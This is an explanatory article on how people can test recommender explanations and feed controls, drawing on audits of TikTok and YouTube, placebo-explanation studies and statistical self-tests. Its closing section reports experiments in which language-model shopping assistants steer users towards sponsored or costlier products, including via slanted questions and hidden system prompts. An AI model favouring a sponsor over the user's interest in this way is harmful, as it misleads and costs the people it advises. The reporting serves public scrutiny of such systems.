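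Sound explanations take attention to follow. People who got the detailed account of the 100 trees looked at the overview about half as often as those with the one-question tree. They also expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often, 7.0 times per person compared with 3.3. The sessions lasted up to two hours and covered at most eight songs, whereas a feed can show hundreds of posts a day. At one minute per explanation, reading the explanations for 200 posts would take more than three hours.

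Participants were poor at telling whether an explanation was inaccurate or incomplete. On a 21-point scale, their ratings of its accuracy and completeness differed by only 1.5 points on average, even when the researchers had made it strong in one and weak in the other. But people with the one-question trees gave the three lowest trust scores, and they were right to be wary. One couldn't understand why loudness kept appearing on the sheets and energy never did. She noticed the oversimplification by comparing several explanations, which any user can do.

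With four or five people in each group, these results are only suggestive. A larger study by the same team supports the view that people can learn how a recommender works. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) gave 62 people a tutorial on an internet radio service, and gave half of them an extra 15 minutes on how it chose songs. That half did better on questions about the system, both on the first day and five days later. Neither group's average score changed significantly between the two tests, so a few days of use taught people little beyond the tutorial. The participants whose understanding improved most were also more likely to get the radio to play what they wanted, though this may be because the keenest users did better at both.

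Most platforms don't offer a human tutor, and users may have little reason to study an explanation anyway. The 2013 paper cites earlier research in which people showed very little interest in any kind of explanation when they had no direct control over the system's reasoning.

### False reasons on TikTok

A user of a commercial feed rarely knows enough about the system to judge whether an explanation is sound. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) solved part of this problem with sock-puppet accounts, which are run by a script. Because the researchers controlled everything the accounts did on TikTok, they could compare each reason TikTok gave with what the account had actually done.

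One account had never written a comment, yet for 34 per cent of the videos TikTok recommended to it, the explanation included "You commented on similar videos". Many other explanations were also incompatible with what the accounts had done. The explanations always included generic reasons too, such as "This video is popular in your country", which give the user no information about how TikTok has profiled her.

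TikTok's wording makes its explanations hard to refute. Social Media Today noticed that TikTok says its reasons for showing a video "may include" those on the list. An explanation that lists a video's popularity therefore holds whether or not popularity was why TikTok showed it. But a comment the account never posted can't have been a reason. TikTok's software may have misclassified some other action as a comment, or attached phrases without checking them against the account's history. Auditors can't tell from outside which happened, but in either case the user gets a false reason.

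Most people couldn't have caught this error. Someone who never comments would spot it, but someone who comments every day would find the same line plausible. A stated reason is informative only if it appears more often when it is true than when it is false. Suppose comments influence one in ten of a regular commenter's recommendations, and TikTok shows the comment line for 40 per cent of those and for 34 per cent of the rest, the same rate as for the silent account. When she sees the line, the chance that comments played a part rises from 10 per cent to just under 12, so she has learned almost nothing, even though the explanation may have satisfied her.

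The 34 per cent comes from a single account, and TikTok may have fixed the problem since. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that changes in the platform and its content complicated an attempt to repeat earlier sock-puppet studies of TikTok's recommendations. It concludes that findings from one-off audits often hold only in the short term. The audit of the explanations is therefore good evidence that a large platform has shown users false reasons, but only weak evidence of how often TikTok does so now.

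### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation can also raise trust without stating a cause. In a well-known experiment, a researcher asked people in a library if she could use the photocopier before them. When the job was small, 60 per cent agreed if she gave no reason and 94 per cent agreed if she said she was in a rush. When she said "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93 per cent agreed.

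In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues looked for the same effect in a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and whose least favorite food was salad. For lunch, the app recommended salad and offered two alternatives. One group saw no explanations. A second saw placebo explanations, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third saw explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and the system's certainty.

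| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Placebo | "Real" explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eight of the ten people in the placebo group also agreed that the explanations had made the algorithm easier to understand. The four who chose salad said they wanted the best result for the mother and gave the algorithm's recommendation more weight than her tastes.

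The "real" explanations were also fictional. The app was a mock-up with fixed meals, so it had no algorithm to calculate calories or a level of certainty. The experiment compared an empty explanation with a detailed made-up one, and people trusted both.

The study was small, and all the participants had a background in information technology. If explanations made no difference to the choice of meal, a gap as large as 0 against 4 would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time. Ooge, Kato and Verbert found different results in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, in which 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 used a website that recommends mathematics exercises. Real explanations raised a broad measure of trust compared with both no explanation and a placebo, a statement that the website's algorithm had calculated the recommendation. The placebo made no significant difference. But with 12 or 13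 pupils in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, of more than one standard deviation.

In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *My, my, how can I resist you?*, people guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI. The researchers gave some of them bogus explanations, which sound plausible but don't reflect how the AI reached its prediction. People who saw these explanations were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw none. Participants tended to stick with their own intuition.

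The results may differ because people have opinions about songs and pupils know roughly how hard an exercise was, but few people can calculate a diet in their heads. If so, empty explanations would work best where users are least able to judge the recommendation. None of these studies tested this directly, and they differ in many other ways. Still, a rise in trust after a platform adds explanations isn't evidence that the explanations inform anyone. Eiband and colleagues suggest comparing real explanations with both placebos and no explanation, to measure what the content adds.

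### Explanations written as nudges

False and empty explanations have a defect that a user could in principle discover. A persuasive explanation may contain only true statements. Halimeh and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations could steer people towards sustainable products, and ran randomised experiments with 529 participants, who chose either instant coffee or a hotel. A recommender matched the products to each person's stated preferences, and a language model wrote the explanations in four versions:

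- The baseline version mentioned only the person's preferences.
- Plain disclosure added facts about sustainability.
- Framing presented those facts in a way meant to make them count for more.
- The social-norm version presented them together with what other people do.

For an invented hotel, plain disclosure might be "this hotel uses 30 per cent less energy than average". A framed version could be "by staying here, you avoid wasting energy", and a version that uses a social norm could be "most guests like you choose a low-energy hotel".

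Stating the sustainability facts plainly left people's choices essentially unchanged. Participants chose the sustainable option 69 per cent of the time with framing and 67 per cent with the social norm, both significantly more often than with the baseline version. The plain version gave the same facts, so the wording made the difference. Participants also rated explanations with sustainability facts more highly, even the plain version, so ratings are a poor guide to how strongly an explanation influences choices.

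The texts changed what participants read about each product but not which products the recommender offered. A difference between two versions of a text therefore can't reflect a difference in why the system picked the product. The explanation was itself a nudge, added after the recommender had selected the products.

Halimeh and colleagues stress that people kept all their options and were no less satisfied with their choices. That was satisfaction with the choice, not with a stay at the hotel, so it doesn't rule out overselling. Many participants would probably approve of the goal, but a booking site could use the same instructions to have a language model promote the hotels that pay it the highest commission. A guest who checked every fact in the text would find no error and would have no plain version to compare it with.

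She can write one herself by crossing out everything except the checkable facts about the hotel, then compare those facts across the alternatives. If her preference changes, the wording probably influenced her original choice.

### Removing the cited reason

The quickest way to check an explanation is to look up the fact it cites. A user who reads "because you watched a video about bread" can open her viewing history. If no such video is there, and she hasn't deleted it, the explanation is false. Finding the video shows only that the explanation could be true.

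She can go further by removing the cited reason. She deletes the bread video from her history, or unfollows the account the platform named, and reloads the feed to see whether the recommendation persists. This lets her check the explanation without trusting the platform's own calculation of what it would have recommended otherwise.

A user can learn little from a single attempt. If the recommended video disappears, the deletion may be the cause, but feeds change constantly, and many recommendations would have disappeared anyway. X, for example, filters out posts the user has already seen, so a post can vanish because she looked at it. If the video stays, the cited reason wasn't necessary that day, but it may still have contributed, as bread did in the earlier example when pasta and cake together were enough to keep the video in the feed.

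A better test compares the recommendations she interferes with to similar ones she leaves alone. Suppose she lists 20 recommended videos, each with a different watched video as its stated reason. She groups similar recommendations into pairs and tosses a coin to choose which one in each pair to test. She then deletes the watched videos cited for those ten from her history and leaves the other ten alone. The next day, 2 of the 10 tested recommendations are still there, compared with 7 of the other 10. The three untested recommendations that disappeared show how much the feed changes by itself. A gap this wide would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time if the deletions had no effect. With 40 recommendations and the same proportions, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

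Several things can still confuse the result:

- The platform may take time to act on a deletion, or may reuse an old list, as X can after a quick refresh.
- Deleting a video from the visible history may not delete it from the data the platform keeps, and it doesn't undo what a model learned from it in training. The recommendation could then persist even though the explanation was correct.
- Opening a video to read its explanation is itself behaviour that the system may record as interest.
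- Unfollowing an account does more than remove a reason, because the system may treat it as a sign of dislike. The recommendation could then disappear even if the follow had played no part in it.
- Deleting ten videos changes her whole profile, which may affect the recommendations she left alone.

When a post stays in the feed after the user unfollows the account, the result is especially hard to interpret on X, because its ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A post could score well enough to remain even if following the account had raised its position.

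The test also works only for reasons that the user can remove. She can delete a video she watched, but she can't make another video less popular in her country or change what "people similar to you" have chosen.

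## Testing whether the controls work

Deleting a video cited in an explanation tests that one explanation, while controls let a user test the feed more broadly. She can press "not interested", change a setting or type a request, then watch what happens. This is an experiment, so she needs a clear prediction, enough observations, and some idea of what the feed would have shown if she had left it alone.

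### What the controls promise

The oldest controls are buttons that act on a single item. Facebook users can hide a reel (a short video), which, according to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, "helps the system show you fewer similar reels". Lists of topics are newer. Social Media Today reports that Instagram began testing one for reels, called Your Algorithm, in October 2025 and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and then to the main feed. Users see the topics Instagram has inferred from their activity and can add or remove topics.

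Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, describes two other kinds of control. TikTok's Manage Topics lets people adjust how much they see of a subject, though TikTok says the setting doesn't remove any subject entirely. Instagram's reset starts a user's recommendations over, and they then adapt to what she does next.

The newest controls accept written instructions. Facebook's version of Your Algorithm, which Meta announced in October 2026, lets people add topics and explain in their own words why they liked or disliked a post. Meta promises in *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) that recommendations will change within the same session. Threads, Meta's text-based network, has a similar tool called Dear Algo. People write a request as a public post, and others can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. The effect lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *meta lets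 threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.

To test any of these, the user first has to turn the promise into something that could fail.

| Control | Promise | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a reel | Fewer similar reels | Similar reels stay as common as they would have been anyway |
| TikTok's Manage Topics | More or less of a subject | The subject's share doesn't move (one leftover video proves nothing) |
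| Instagram's reset | A fresh start | Old interests dominate before she has done anything to revive them |
| Facebook's Your Algorithm | A response in the same session | The next few screens look the same as before |
| Threads' Dear Algo | A change for three days | No change, or one that fades on the first day |

Most of these promises are vague, since "fewer" could mean one fewer in a hundred. Trattner points out that reducing a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests, and he wants platforms to tell people which one they are making. A pause with an end date would be much easier to test, because a single recommended video on the topic before that date would show that it had failed. Even the three-day limit on Threads is hard to use as a test. One use Meta suggests is asking for more posts during a live basketball game, and basketball posts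 would become less common after the game with or without the tool.

The user and the platform also have to agree on what a topic includes. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added "snowboarding" and soon saw a clip with that label that showed skiing. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, explains where the labels come from in a text that Civic Tech Field Guide reposted. Ranking systems place similar items close together on a kind of map, and language models can now describe a cluster on that map in words. Skiing is presumably near snowboarding. A user who removes "snowboarding" can't see what else the cluster includes. The reporter also got an error message when asking for fewer adverts.

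### A request among other signals

Meta writes that Facebook combines a user's written request with information it already has about their tastes. This is sensible, since nobody could write down everything they like, but it means users can't tell from the feed how much their request affected it.

Suppose she asks for fewer disaster videos. The platform lowers the score of every disaster video by an amount that depends on how much weight its engineers have given to requests.

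| Situation | Disaster video | Local news video | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform ignores the request | 0.9 | 0.6 | Disaster |
| Request has a weight of 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Disaster |
| Request has a weight of 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Local news |
| Weight of 0.4, after she watches another disaster video to the end | 0.7 | 0.6 | Disaster |

The first two rows look identical on her screen, although in the second the platform did what it promised. In the fourth, the request still has its full weight, but her behaviour has raised the disaster video's score from 0.9 to 1.1 before the penalty, so she might conclude that her request has expired. Trattner worries about this case and asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with what the person does afterwards. In his example, someone reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results. The friend turns out to be fine,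 but the feed keeps showing material about the illness. If the reader asks it to stop and then opens one more article, a platform that treats the request as one signal among many may take the click as a change of mind.

Facebook's formula isn't public, but a research system shows one way to build such a tool. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add a single term to the usual weighted sum:

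score = engagement score + (weight of the request × how well the item fits the request)

The difficult part is judging how well each item fits a user's request. A language model could do this, but a large platform may have billions of items, and the model would have to judge them all again for every new request. The researchers therefore used language models to prepare training examples in advance. One model generated requests of ten kinds, from simple filters to hopes of personal growth, and another scored how well sampled films met them, which produced 220,000 examples. The researchers then trained a faster system to imitate those scores. It turns the user and her request into one list of numbers and each film into another, then matches the lists the way X does when it searches for posts. It can compute the films' lists beforehand, so each new request requires only one new list.

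That calculation takes little compute, so the system can apply the request to the whole catalogue. This matters when a user asks for something unusual. If a platform applies her request only after collecting its candidates, it can't add a film it left out.

Carroll and colleagues first tested the system in simulation. They picked pairs of people from the MovieLens ratings and had a language model write requests to turn the first person's recommendations into the second's. Filters for genre and decade alone removed much of the difference between the two sets of recommendations. Adding written requests removed 30 to 45 per cent of the remaining difference.

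Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, then spent eight minutes with the filters alone and eight minutes with the filters plus a text box, in varying order.

| | Filters only | Filters and written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Felt in control (out of 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Found it easy to express preferences (out of 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfied with the recommendations (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
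| Share of films they had already seen | 15% | 5% |
| Share of films they marked as interesting | 14% | 16% |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant, but the researchers had given the request a weight of 0.995. They combined each film's rank by engagement with its rank by fit with the request. If the two weights add up to 1, as they normally do in such a blend, being 1,000 places lower by engagement counted against a film only as much as being five places lower by fit. A company that earns money from engagement may choose a much smaller weight for the request. The study shows that a written request can work when designers give it enough weight, but users of a commercial feed don't know whether the designers have done so.

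### Controls that work as placebos

The Letterboxd users compared a text box with no text box. They didn't compare it with a text box that did nothing, which could matter because people like having controls even when the controls have no effect.

For *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues tested an experimental social media feed in an interview study and an online study. Some participants had settings that worked, while others had settings that changed the feed at random. People were more satisfied with a feed that had controls than with one without them, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't behave as they expected, they often assumed it was their fault, even if the setting was random. Facebook users who blamed themselves for missing a friend's posts had made a similar mistake.

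Users can't easily tell from a feed whether a control is broken. Someone who moves a slider towards "more news from close friends" gets a new set of posts, some of them from close friends, whether or not the slider works, and has no earlier version of the same feed for comparison.

The best-known experiment in favour of controls shows how hard it is to separate users' feelings about controls from the controls' effects. For *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders*, Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues recruited 267 adult Facebook users in the United States to try a program that recommended bands. The program weighted each of a user's friends by how many liked bands they had in common, then ranked other bands by the total weight of the friends who liked them. Participants could change the weights of their own liked bands in a third of the conditions, the weights of their friends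 in another third, and nothing in the rest. Afterwards, half the conditions showed only the list of ten recommendations, and the other half showed a diagram linking the user's bands to friends and those friends to the recommendations.

Both the weights and the diagram made people feel they understood the program better. People who understood it better felt more in control, thought more highly of the recommendations and were more satisfied. But their ratings of the bands themselves hardly changed. These averaged 3.27 stars out of five with no control, 3.15 for people who had adjusted the weights of their bands and 3.38 for those who had adjusted the weights of their friends.

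The diagram raised satisfaction by about 0.4 standard deviations, even though it appeared after the program had chosen the bands and so couldn't have improved them. The increase may still have been warranted. People who saw the diagram recognised more of the bands, perhaps because it reminded them which friend had played them a song, and they may have judged the list more accurately as a result. The weights did change the recommendations, but no group had weights that did nothing, so the experiment can't show how much of the weights' benefit came from the changed recommendations.

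In the Letterboxd study, the share of already-seen films fell from 15 to 5 per cent. This is better evidence that the text box works than the satisfaction scores are, because a text box that had no effect would have left the share roughly unchanged. But the fall shows only that the list changed, not that it followed the request.

### What audits of YouTube's buttons found

Auditors can avoid the placebo problem by counting recommendations instead of asking people how they feel. Two audits did this for YouTube's buttons and got very different figures.

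The first study, *Does This Button Work?* (2022), used 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension from the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for a healthier internet. The extension added a "stop recommending" button to YouTube's videos, and Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of the platform's own kinds of feedback. In a comparison group, it sent nothing. The extension recorded more than 500 million recommendations. Research assistants judged whether pairs of videos were similar, and Mozilla trained a model on their judgments to find later recommendations that resembled a video the person had rejected.

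| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with sending nothing |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

People whose button sent "not interested" saw 11 per cent fewer videos like the ones they had rejected than people in the comparison group did. YouTube objected that it doesn't intend its controls to block whole topics or viewpoints, since that could create echo chambers. This is a fair point about what the button is meant to do, but a user who presses it probably expects a larger reduction.

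The second audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024), used scripted accounts known as sock puppets. Each account watched many videos on one topic until that topic took up more of its homepage, then repeatedly tried a single method of getting rid of it. Pressing "not interested" on homepage recommendations worked best. It significantly reduced unwanted recommendations for every topic tested, and removed 88 per cent of them on average. None of the methods had much effect on the videos that YouTube recommends beside one that is playing.

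The same button prevented 11 per cent of unwanted recommendations in Mozilla's audit and 88 per cent in the puppet audit. The designs may account for much of the gap. The puppets had short histories, with one strong interest that the researchers had just created, and they pressed the button persistently. Mozilla's volunteers had years of viewing history and kept watching whatever they liked, which may have included videos similar to the ones they rejected. The audits also counted different things. Mozilla counted videos similar to a particular rejected one, while the puppet audit counted any videos on the homepage about the unwanted topic. A user with an old account who presses the button now and then should expect something closer to Mozilla's result. Someone who wants to remove a recent interest, and will press the button every time that interest appears, has reason to expect a better result.

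Both audits are also several years old, and YouTube may have changed the buttons since. There is even less public evidence on the tools that take written instructions. The Engadget reporter's snowboarding clip is a single observation, and Trattner, writing a month after Facebook's launch, describes testing such corrections over time as the next step. He proposes checking whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" reduces a topic against a suitable baseline. Researchers could run both checks with three sets of puppet accounts. One set would type a request, the second would type an irrelevant request, and the third would type nothing. The second set would show whether the feed responds to the meaning of a request or just reshuffles whenever someone types.

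### A test one user could run

A user can try a smaller version. She picks a topic she is tired of, such as cookery, and writes down what will count as cookery before she starts. She records the first 20 items in her feed on each of ten visits, asks for less cookery, and then does the same for another ten visits. If 40 of the 200 items before the request were about cookery and 24 of the 200 afterwards were, the share fell from 20 to 12 per cent.

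To see whether chance could explain the drop, she can divide it by the amount that such differences typically vary:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items, and p is the share in both periods combined, 64 out of 400, or 16 per cent. The drop is 0.08 and the square root is about 0.037, so z is about 2.2. If the request had no effect, a z beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur less than one time in twenty, so she has some evidence that the feed changed. The size of the change is much less certain, because the 95 per cent interval for the drop runs from about 1 point to 15. The request may have removed anywhere from a twentieth to three-quarters of the cookery.

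| Items recorded in each period | Cookery before | Cookery after | z | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 6 | 1.1 | −6 to 22 points |
| 200 | 40 | 24 | 2.2 | 1 to 15 points |
| 800 | 160 | 96 | 4.4 | 4 to 12 points |

The shares are the same in every row. Someone who looks at 50 items before and 50 after, which is more careful than most people would be, can't distinguish a control that removes two-fifths of a topic from one that does nothing. If the true shares are 20 and 12 per cent, a test with 200 items in each period will detect the difference only about six times in ten. Detecting it eight times in ten would take about 330 items in each period.

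The formula also treats each item as a separate draw, but items shown in the same visit tend to be alike. One visit may bring six cookery videos because a celebrity chef is in the news, and the next may bring none. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per visit and ρ measures how alike the items within a visit are. With 20 items per visit and a ρ of 0.05, the divisor is 1.95. Her 200 items then carry about as much information as 103 independent ones, z falls to about 1.6, and the evidence is no longer convincing. Spreading the count over more visits, with fewer items from each, would help more than scrolling further each time.

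A larger count wouldn't show whether the feed would have changed anyway, without her request. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* states that the models and the signals they use "change frequently". Meta (2025) also announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise their content and adverts, so asking the chatbot for a recipe halfway through her test may spoil the result. She therefore needs a comparison account with a similar history but no request. A friend with similar tastes could record her own feed over the same weeks.

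| | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account with the request | 40 of 200 (20%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 8 points |
| Comparison account | 38 of 200 (19%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 4 points |

Half of the drop would apparently have happened without the request, leaving 4 points to attribute to it. The comparison adds its own random variation, so the interval around that figure runs from about −6 to 14 even if the items are independent. The comparison removes a source of error, but she can't tell from the result whether the request did anything. Researchers get round this by using many accounts and randomly choosing which ones make the request, as Mozilla did.

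If she has no suitable friend, she can compare topics within her own feed, using the coin-toss method from the deletion test. She needs five pairs of about equally common topics that she could do without, and asks the app to show less of one topic in each pair. If the request does nothing, either topic in a pair is equally likely to fall further, so the chance that the topic she chose falls further in all five pairs is 1 in 32. A change in the app that affects all her topics equally won't distort the result. The test does exaggerate the effect a little, because other topics fill the space left by the posts the platform removes.

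The user's own behaviour is harder to keep constant. After asking for less cookery, she may scroll past it faster, and the platform will learn from that too, so her feed may improve even if the platform ignored the request. A scripted account can behave identically before and after the request, which a person can only try to do. She may also be more willing to class a borderline video as cookery before the request than after it, so somebody else should label the screenshots without knowing which week they came from.

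### Steering without a button

Scrolling faster is also a form of control, and participants in Vaccaro's study often preferred it to the official settings. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how much effort this kind of control takes for someone whose impulses conflict with her considered preferences. Shirali answers with a mathematical model that uses no data and builds on Kleinberg and colleagues' work on the impulsive and reflective selves.

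In one of Shirali's examples, a woman wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. Her reflective self decides whether to accept each of the app's proposals, and her impulsive self then decides how long she listens. She listens to the singer for longer, so an app that maximises listening time does better by proposing the singer. She can show the app what kind of listener she is by refusing, but then she goes without music for a turn.

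Suppose calm music is worth 5 to her and the singer 4.5, and that each future turn counts for γ times as much as the one before it, where γ is less than 1. If she always accepts the singer, the total is 4.5/(1 − γ). If she refuses once, and the app then switches to calm music for good, she gets nothing now and a total of 5γ/(1 − γ) later. Refusing pays only if γ is more than 4.5/5, or 0.9. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many turns ahead a person takes into account. Hers has to be longer than 10. In general, the horizon must exceed

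value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

A listener who plans less far ahead accepts the singer every time, and the app has in effect trained her. This happens when other listeners' habits have already made the app favour the singer. If enough people share the listener's taste, she has to do less to get the app to suggest calm music.

A button makes the task easier, even if pressing it takes a little effort and gives her nothing in return. She can use it to tell the app what she wants without refusing all the tempting music. Suppose she listens to the singer for ten songs at a time and to calm music for five. If she presses the button and accepts the singer slightly less than half the time, the app gets an average of fewer than five songs each time it proposes the singer, so calm music becomes the better choice for the app too. The table assumes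 that pressing the button is a loss of 0.25 to her.

| Value of calm music | Value of the singer | Horizon needed without a button | Horizon needed with a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 turns | 3.25 turns |
| 5 | 4.5 | 10 turns | 6 turns |
| 5 | 4.9 | 50 turns | 28 turns |

The burden is heaviest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one, which is also when the user has least to gain from steering. The model also optimistically assumes that the user knows exactly what each item is worth to her, and that the app understands her strategy perfectly and acts on the button as soon as doing so is worthwhile. If a platform gave the button little weight, she would be no better off than without it. Still, the model gives a reason beyond convenience to want a "not interested" button. Without one, a user can object to an item only by giving up something she partly enjoys.

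Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, try to measure how far recommenders respond to this kind of steering. In their benchmark, CtrlBench-Rec, language-model agents act as users and click on items to change the recommendations. The agents have three tasks: finding as many items as possible from a target category, shifting the recommendations towards a chosen mixture of interests, and getting away from popular items. The researchers ran the recommenders themselves on public data about films and toys, rather than testing live platforms, and the agents have no buttons or text boxes.

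In the first task, 26 agents that had learned from earlier attempts found more of the target films in 20 rounds than 26 agents that clicked at random, on all five recommenders. On one recommender, they found 9 per cent of the targets against 6.6 per cent. But 100 random agents together found more than the 26 trained ones on every recommender, so using more accounts can match some of what looks like skilful steering. When Zhou and colleagues extended the task to 200 rounds, the best method levelled off at about 55 per cent of the targets. All these figures combine what the whole group found, and a single user would find less.

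Rare items were hard to reach, but so were some common ones. The agents found only 6.8 per cent of the 44 film noir titles in the catalogue and 6.4 per cent of the 471 romances, compared with 19.6 per cent of the war films. Zhou and colleagues suggest that romances are scattered across the recommender's map because they have so many other attributes, so clicking on one does little to bring up the rest. In the second task, agents with a strong existing interest had to replace it with a different one, and the recommendations didn't shift until about the ninth round. A user who gives up after three or four clicks could wrongly conclude that a feed like this can't be steered.

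### People who don't ask

All of this assumes that users press buttons and know what they want, but many people do neither. In a survey of 300 American YouTube users by Liu, Wu and Resnick, 44 per cent didn't know that the "not interested" button existed. Most of those who knew about it had used it, and they rated its effectiveness 3.4 out of 5. Social Media Today predicts that people won't use Instagram's topic list and suspects that Meta is counting on this, but it offers no figures.

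People do use controls in some settings. Slokom and Bellogin (2026), in *Beyond Centralization*, ran a film recommender for 53 days with 22 participants, who could switch between personalised and more varied recommendations at any time. Participants changed their settings 248 times in total, or about once every five days per person. But they had volunteered for a study of user control, and the switches were easy to see in the interface. On an ordinary platform the controls may be several menus deep, and Meta's *User Control* notes that the available controls vary by region and device.

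Some people wouldn't know what to ask for even if the control were easy to find. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, interviewed 12 young daily users of the Chinese apps Xiaohongshu and Douyin. All 12 complained of repetitive feeds, but nine couldn't say what they would rather see. Eight just kept scrolling. Three had tried marking posts as "not interested", and one of them said the app replaced those posts with more from the same category. Another participant said she couldn't search for a hobby she had never heard of.

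Xie and Qi built an assistant that starts the conversation. For example, it tells the user that three-quarters of her feed is food and fashion and that she tends to pause on travel posts, then offers a few options to click. In a laboratory study with 28 people, those who used it explored 7.4 categories on average, compared with 4.1 for those who had to start the conversation themselves. The typical user of the assistant typed nothing. The options make the feed easy to steer, but the software that arranges the feed also chooses the options, and the number of categories explored doesn't show whether people found anything worthwhile.

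The opening remark may be more useful than the options because it gives a user who might only feel vaguely bored a number to check. Once she hears that her feed is three-quarters food and fashion, she can count the next 50 posts to check whether that is roughly true, and count again after asking for less. Trattner warns that controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings. The same limit applies to the feed without profiling that EU law requires very large platforms to offer, because users have to know about it to choose it.

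## Evaluating an assistant that recommends in conversation

Xie and Qi's assistant helped people adjust a feed that they could still check themselves. Many people now skip the feed or the shop's list and ask a chatbot what to buy. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT which moisturiser is best, and it ranks CeraVe first and calls it "Best overall".

An online shop would show a shopper dozens of moisturisers and let her sort them by price. A chatbot names one or a few and gives a fluent reason for each. It selects the products, describes them and advises her in the same few sentences, so she has no separate menu, label or default setting to examine. If she asks why it left out a cheaper cream, the answer comes from the same model that chose the products.

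A chatbot can also steer a shopper before it recommends anything, through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this on 40 simulated shopping tasks. The sponsored product was the best choice in 16 of them. After a neutral question about the shopper's needs, a language model picked the sponsored product in 40 per cent of the tasks. After a question slanted towards the sponsor, it picked that product in 70 per cent, including 12 tasks in which another product was better. Real shoppers may answer differently, but they would have little reason to suspect a question about their needs.

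### What OpenAI says about its adverts

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October it had extended them to 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says that people on the Free and Go plans may see a labelled advert below an answer. OpenAI chooses the advert using the current conversation, the advertiser's text and targeting, and, if the user has left personalisation on, her past chats and ChatGPT's memories of her. When several adverts qualify, their order depends on factors including relevance and the advertisers' bids. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of the conversation.

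OpenAI promises on the help page that adverts run on separate systems and don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and that advertisers can't shape or rank those answers. When it launched checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it similarly promised that product results would be unsponsored, although sellers would pay a fee on each sale. Qiu and Mei (2026) say in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* that other large companies also keep adverts visibly apart from answers.

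This separation gives the user a label to look for, but she can't easily verify the promise behind it. She can't find out by asking ChatGPT whether an advert affected its answer, because by default it has no access to the adverts on her screen. She could ask the same questions with adverts switched on and then with the ad-free version of the free plan, but that version has lower limits and fewer tools, which might also change the answers. If the answers matched, she would know only that displaying an advert made no visible difference.

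The boundary is also becoming less simple. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", in which a business sponsors the adviser that people chat with after clicking an advert.

An answer can favour some companies even if no advertiser paid for it. *Incumbent Advantage* describes how language models tend to recommend well-known brands, and cites earlier work in which a product's name, description and place in a list all affected the ranking. Some sellers now write product descriptions to suit chatbots, a practice called generative engine optimisation.

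### What models do when told to favour a sponsor

A company without OpenAI's policy could instruct its chatbot to promote certain products. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The site's system prompt, a set of instructions to the model that users don't see, encouraged the model to favour certain airlines but didn't require it to. The user asked for help choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

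Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. On average, the models recommended it to 64 per cent of users whose details suggested a high income or status, and to 49 per cent of users whose details suggested a low one.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. The ten openly available models recommended the sponsored flight 47 per cent of the time, but that figure depends on which language model classifies the replies. When the researchers used a different classifier, the rate for the same replies rose as high as 71 per cent.

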